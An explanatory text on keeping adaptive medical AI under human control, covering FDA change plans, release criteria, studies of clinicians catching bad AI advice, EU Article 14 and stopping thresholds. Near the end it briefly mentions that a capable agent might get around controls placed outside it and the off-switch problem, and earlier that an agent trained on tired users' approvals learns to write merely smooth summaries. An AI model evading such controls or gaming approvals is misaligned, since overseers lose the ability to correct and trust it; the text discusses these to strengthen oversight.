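A company that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to go back to the regulator. That suits a hip implant better than software that improves every month. In December 2022 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

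- **A description of the changes**, specific enough for the company to test each one.
- **A protocol** for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the company will release the update and tell users.
- **An impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

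The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A plan for a vasopressin adviser might let the company retrain it every three months on new records from the same kinds of patient, and release the new version only if it did at least as well as the old one overall and in each major group. The plan wouldn't let the company extend the adviser to children or have it start setting doses.

These plans can cover only some continual learning. The guidance allows for updates that the software makes automatically, and for versions that differ between hospitals or patients, but the company has to say in advance what may change and how it will check each change. A plan could cover a system that retrains itself overnight and must pass a fixed set of tests before morning, but not one that might learn to do almost anything, because nobody could write the tests. The FDA can also approve adaptation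 as part of the device, as it did in 2023 with the iLet insulin pump.

If the quarterly check on the vasopressin adviser used weighted importance sampling on old records, the company could release a series of worse versions that all passed.

### Results that should block a release

A team should write down its pass marks before it sees any results, which Utah's agreement on prescription renewals failed to do. The numbers below are matters of judgement, and a walking app could reasonably use looser ones than a drug adviser. Any of these results should stop a release until someone has explained and fixed it:

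- The benefit disappears after a reasonable change to the reward or the time step.
- The estimate from old records has an effective sample size below 100, or one patient carries more than 5 per cent of the weight.
- A system that makes life-or-death decisions has evidence only from records, however many patients they cover.
- The proxy improves and the outcome doesn't, as when norepinephrine doses fall but just as many patients die.
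- The trial can't rule out an increase in serious harm that patients would refuse to accept if someone asked them.
- One group of patients does clearly worse, even though the average improves.
- The algorithm seems to learn just as much in simulations where there is nothing to learn.
- During silent running, more than 1 recommendation in 100 changes once late data arrive.
- Staff try to restore the previous version in a rehearsal and can't do it within the time that a patient could safely wait.

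## Overseeing, overruling and stopping a running system

A system can pass every test and still go wrong a year later because it has kept learning, its users have changed or a sensor has started to fail. By then, its testers may have moved on to other work. Oversight means people's ability to see what a running system does and to overrule, correct and stop it.

Suppose a health service gives a walking app like HeartSteps to 2,000 people with high blood pressure and puts a nurse in charge of it. She needs information beyond the step counts that the algorithm is trying to raise, such as who has had a fall. She also needs enough time to look at this information, and the skill to tell a worrying pattern from an ordinary drop in walking during a wet week. She must have the authority to pause the app without first persuading the manager who bought it, and she mustn't be worse off for using that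 authority. If her manager judges her by how many people use the app, or treats every unnecessary pause as a serious mistake, she will probably pause it too rarely.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the overseer shouldn't benefit when the system's output is accepted. People who use AI agents often don't meet this condition, because they have to check work that they also want finished.

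### How well doctors catch dangerous advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, patient notes and a researcher acting as the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the doses an AI recommended, and chose again. The doctor then said whether to stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

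The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. Each doctor received six, two of which were dangerous because they advised far too much or too little of one or both treatments. There were 228 trials in total, 76 of them with unsafe advice.

The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led someone to reject the advice. But they also stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations.

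Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, showed that they looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe. They didn't look more at the AI's explanations, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. They may simply have noticed that the dose was far from what they would have given. In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and let a dangerous dose through.

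The study's conditions made it easier for the doctors to catch errors. The errors were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. The doctors were under no time pressure and had about seven minutes per patient. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors could not get used to a system that was nearly always right. They would probably have caught fewer errors on a busy night with a reliable system and subtler errors.

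### The cost of stopping good advice

Even at those rates, reviewing everything takes a lot of work when errors are rare. Suppose a hospital's system makes 10,000 recommendations, and 1 per cent of them are unsafe.

| | Number | Stopped | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations | 100 | 83 | 17 |
| Safe recommendations | 9,900 | 2,871 | 7,029 |

For every unsafe recommendation that the doctors stop, they also stop about 35 safe ones. At seven minutes each, the reviews take nearly 1,170 hours, or 14 hours for each unsafe recommendation stopped. If asking for senior help also counts as stopping a recommendation, only eight unsafe ones get through. But the doctors in the study also asked for help after 36 per cent of safe recommendations, so senior doctors would have many requests to handle.

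Stopping a safe recommendation does no harm if the doctor's own choice is just as good, but it does if the system is better than the doctors, which is usually the reason for having it. Suppose an unsafe recommendation does 100 points of harm if someone carries it out, and each safe one that a doctor replaces does the patient 1 point of harm. Review then prevents 8,300 points of harm and causes 2,871, so it is clearly worth having. If the system is better by 3 points per decision, review causes 8,613 points of harm, and patients would do slightly better without it.

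Improving the system also weakens the case for review. If the loss is again 1 point, checking every recommendation does more harm than good once fewer than about 1 in 290 are unsafe, unless the doctors also learn to stop fewer of the safe ones.

Festor and colleagues call the difficulty a "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system that improves on current practice has to recommend things doctors wouldn't have done, and at the bedside an improvement can look just like a mistake. The OVISS rule for septic shock, for example, would have given vasopressin to far more patients than doctors did. Doctors with a veto would probably have used it most often where the rule departed from their habits, which are the only cases where the rule could have helped.

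Some evidence suggests that people waste good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't measure why access helped so little. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the wrong questions.

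### Trusting the system too much

Overseers can also make the opposite mistake of accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it, a tendency called *automation bias*. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists scored mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

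| Radiologists | Correct scores when the suggestion was right | Correct scores when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These radiologists did much worse than Festor's doctors, probably because a wildly wrong dose is easier to recognise than a wrong mammogram score. The experiment had far more errors than a real product would, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the percentages don't apply to clinics. But even long experience only partly protected the radiologists from being misled by wrong scores.

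A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a small study also in Sánchez's review, ten British breast-screening readers working unaided found 71 per cent of a set of cancers that an AI had failed to flag. When they used the AI, they found 39 per cent of them.

Warning people about automation bias may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to Sánchez, its 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, and those given advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

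### Whether overseers lose their skills

An overseer who rarely does the work herself may become worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation": as machines improve, people get less practice for the rare moments when they must take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that the damage can spread through training. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, the agent will learn to write smooth summaries.

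The direct evidence on skill is mixed. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The drop may have another cause, such as a difference in patients between the two periods.

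A later and larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 per cent of procedures before using AI, 39.5 per cent while using it and 36.3 per cent without it afterwards. The last figure isn't reliably different from the first, so there is no clear sign that they lost or gained skill. The experienced doctors' unaided results didn't change significantly either.

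These studies therefore don't fully support the slogan of Mitchell and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose, or how fast. Until someone knows, an organisation can have its overseers regularly do some of the work unaided, which costs little and also shows whether they still can.

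### Green's objection to oversight rules

If overseers often fail, a law that requires them may do harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some let officials override the software, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies requires, and that the policies then make it easier for a government to adopt a bad system, because the government can point to the person overseeing it.

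That person also takes the blame. Detroit police arrested a man because a facial recognition system falsely matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the system's makers, not the detective, had chosen to deploy it.

Overrides can also make decisions worse. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which let judges consult a risk score when sentencing but upheld the sentence in question because the judge would have imposed it without the score. A score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then has to be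 good enough to justify those changes.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the task, and give evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects of them. The public would then review the case, and the agency couldn't go ahead without approval. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software was. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone.

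His claim about people's abilities is too sweeping, since Festor's doctors caught most of the dangerous doses, and he himself cites a child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But his second argument requires only that agencies rely on oversight without checking whether it works, and few of the policies he examined cite any evidence that it does. His remedy also has gaps. Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check and went ahead despite their objections, so a public review protects people only if it can end in a refusal. Approval before adoption covers only the system as it was at the time, so a learning system would need a new review whenever it had changed enough.

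### Reviewing fewer decisions more carefully

Most replies to Green and to Mitchell and colleagues accept that people can't check everything. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, say that approving each step becomes impossible as agents take on longer tasks. They want people to decide at chosen points, depending on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Singapore's own guidelines list four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

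This can work well if something can pick out the risky cases. Suppose that, in the hospital example, a simple rule, such as flagging any dose outside the usual range, flags 1,000 of the 10,000 recommendations, including 80 of the 100 unsafe ones. Doctors review only the flagged recommendations and stop them at the same rates as before. The last two columns give the total harm in points.

| What doctors review | Unsafe ones carried out | Safe ones stopped | Harm if each safe stop costs 1 | Harm if it costs 3 |
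|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Everything | 17 | 2,871 | 4,571 | 10,313 |
| Flagged cases only | 34 | 267 | 3,667 | 4,201 |

Reviewing only the flagged cases lets twice as many unsafe recommendations through as reviewing everything, but does less harm overall and takes a tenth of the time. If the flag caught only 40 of the 100, however, reviewing everything would again be better with a penalty of 1 point, though not with a penalty of 3.

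Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening that had encouraging results. Software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist instead of two read most of the low-risk ones. Among 105,934 women, the new method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that were found between screenings were no more common under the new method. The trial didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

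*Batch review* means checking a finished block of work all together. The walking app makes 70,000 decisions a week for 2,000 users, too many for a nurse to approve one by one. She could instead review a weekly summary of the 30 users whose pattern of prompts changed most. This may reveal patterns that can't be seen in single decisions, but it suits only actions that can wait a week for correction.

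A second AI can also help people check the first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light summarizing three other models' ratings of each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. The models can also all make the same error, and a green light would then probably mislead a doctor more than no light.

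An organisation can relax its checks as a system proves reliable, for example by moving from approval to veto. Bengio and colleagues say autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default", but it is hard to choose the evidence for this. If doctors' approval rate rises from 90 to 98 per cent, the system may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' reports of this "approval fatigue". They also cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but interrupt more often, so approving fewer actions by hand needn't mean paying less attention.

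Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to test whether overseers catch them. A doctor who reviews 100 recommendations a month would see about 12 unsafe ones a year, and perhaps nobody would learn which ones she missed. Planting five errors a month would provide 60 clear tests a year, but the software would have to keep any she approved from reaching a patient. They also suggest that she write down her own decision before seeing the system's. They warn that measuring overseers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may start working to score well on the measure.

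Another problem is that a learning system's good record comes partly from earlier versions. An app that updates every night might have made safe decisions for three years, but the version now running made only the last day's.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems. Under the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

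- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state"

When software identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

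These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Kind of system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already come under EU safety law | From 2 August 2028 |
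| Systems already in use before those dates | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The first group would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the second group.

Article 14 covers information, competence and authority fairly well, and a separate article requires organisations to give overseers training and support. But it sets no test of whether overseers catch errors, an omission Green also criticised in earlier policies. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard if trained doctors still follow bad advice. The rule on older systems leaves another gap, because a company could argue that nightly learning changes a system's behaviour but not its design. A walking app would probably fall outside Article 14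 unless it counted as a medical device, so its operator would have to choose most of the safeguards.

### Outcomes and groups to watch

The health service with 2,000 users should first measure outcomes that the algorithm isn't optimizing, such as blood pressure, falls, steps over the whole day, and how many people mute or delete the app. A measure stops working as a check once it becomes part of the reward. The same happens more slowly if the team keeps adjusting the reward until blood pressure looks good, so someone outside the team should keep at least one measure hidden from the team.

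Clinicians can't make up for a lack of such measurements by staying alert. According to Sánchez, hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial sepsis warning system before independent researchers had tested it. When they tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at one group of hospitals, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw the alerts one patient at a time hadn't been able to detect this.

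The walking app also needs a comparison group. Suppose 200 users, chosen at random and with their agreement, wear the wristband but get no prompts. If the standard deviation of blood pressure between people is 15 points, the service can estimate the app's average effect to within about 2.2 points. It would probably detect a 3-point improvement but not a 1-point improvement.

The average result can improve while some people do badly. If 1,800 users gain 200 steps a day and 200 with bad knees lose 300, the average still rises by 150. The nurse should therefore check results by age, sex, health condition and working hours. If she checks 20 groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, she should expect about one false alarm each time. She should therefore confirm a bad result on the next month's data before changing anything, unless someone may be getting hurt.

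Some of these checks need sensitive data. In an American case also discussed in Sánchez's review, an algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients. Researchers could find this only because they had data on race. They estimated that using a direct measure of illness would have raised Black patients' share of the places from 18 to 47 per cent. The EU regulation that postponed Article 14 also lets more organisations use sensitive data to look for such bias, though only where strictly necessary.

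### Complaints and appeals

Users notice things that no sensor records. The walking app could have one button for "bad time" and another for "I'm hurt or unwell", and a nurse could read every report of injury or illness within a working day. Neither button should affect the reward, or the algorithm might learn to send its prompts to people who never complain.

Green points out that appeals put the work on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know how to complain or don't have the time. Most people who dislike a walking app will just delete it, so the service should phone a random sample of those who leave, perhaps 20 a month, and ask why.

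If an insurer cut a member's discount because the app had recorded too few walks, she would need a formal appeal, which she doesn't need for a prompt she can ignore. She would also need a record of what the app had counted and a person with the power to restore the discount. The discount should continue until that person has decided.

### When to stop, and what to stop to

The service should fix its stopping thresholds before launch, because afterwards staff can explain away another bad month. Suppose 2,000 people like these would have about four serious falls a month without the app. The nurse could stop the app at eight serious falls in a month or wait until ten.

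| Threshold | False alarms if the app is harmless | Average time to react if it doubles the number of falls |
|---|---|---|
| 8 falls in a month | About one every 20 months | About 2 months |
| 10 falls in a month | About one every 10 years | About 3½ months |

Eight is the better choice here, because pausing a walking app for a fortnight does little harm. It would be a harder decision for a system that prevented deaths. Other thresholds could work in the same way:

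- After one report of chest pain or a fall following a prompt, the app goes silent for that user until the nurse has spoken to her.
- If people with the prompts delete the app at twice the rate of the comparison group for a month, the algorithm stops learning and the chance of a prompt drops to 20 per cent at most.
- If a year's data rule out a 3-point improvement in blood pressure, the service closes the programme, even if step counts are excellent.

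These responses differ in severity, as Bengio and colleagues also recommend. Theirs range from slowing an agent down, through cutting off its access to sensitive resources, to shutting it down permanently. They want the controls to sit outside the agent, where it can't interfere with them. The off-switch model describes when a system would have a reason to leave its switch alone. That reason matters less if the system can't reach the switch, but it still matters, because Bengio and colleagues accept that a capable enough agent might find a way around the controls. A walking app that can only send messages has no way to do that.

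Every system needs a safe fallback for when it is stopped. For the walking app, this is silence, together with a note telling users that the prompts have paused, so that nobody takes the silence as advice to rest. The toothbrushing app's last fallback, prompting at random half the time, would be a poor choice here after a run of falls. An insulin pump that simply stopped would put its user in danger within hours, so its fallback has to include injections and someone who knows the doses.

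The service may prefer to return to an earlier version, which requires keeping a nightly copy of every user's policy. It must also find out what went wrong. If the wristbands had been counting washing-up as walking since March, restoring February's version and letting it learn again from the same data would recreate the fault, so staff would have to remove the bad data first. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers want ways to undo an agent's actions as well as stop them. However, the service can't undo prompts it has already sent, and restoring an earlier version won't make a user who has learned to ignore the app start paying attention again.

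### Redress

Some harm will happen before anyone reaches a threshold. A user who breaks her wrist on ice ten minutes after a prompt could hardly prove that the algorithm caused it, since she might have gone out anyway. The service could instead pay fixed compensation for any serious injury on a walk that began within half an hour of a prompt, regardless of fault. Five such claims a year at £3,000 each would cost £7.50 per user. The organisation that chose the app and set its goal should pay. If the nurse who was watching the dashboard were held responsible instead, she would be in the same position as the detective in Detroit.
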